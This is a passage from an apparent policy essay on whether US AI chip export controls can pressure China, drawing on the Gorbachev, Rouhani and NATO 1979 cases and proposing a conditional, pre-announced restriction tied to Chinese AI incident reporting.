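Two cases cannot show that all six conditions are necessary, and some of the failures probably met several of them. But the chip controls currently meet none of the six fully. Washington could meet the first fairly quickly by saying what it wants. It could also propose better terms, although McGuire and Amodei would both object to any that let China catch up. Making relief credible would take longer. The fifth condition is largely beyond American control. Washington did not choose Gorbachev or Rouhani, and most of the pressure was in place before either man took office.

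NATO's 1979 decision also suggests an untried way for Washington to use a chip rule. The alliance announced a deployment four years ahead and said what would prevent it. The November 2026 rule has a 90-day deadline, but BIS attached no offer to it. Washington could announce the next restriction well in advance and promise to drop it if Beijing accepted a specific, checkable step, such as full reporting of serious AI incidents. Beijing's answer would be much better evidence for or against the pressure claim than its response to a rule it cannot prevent.
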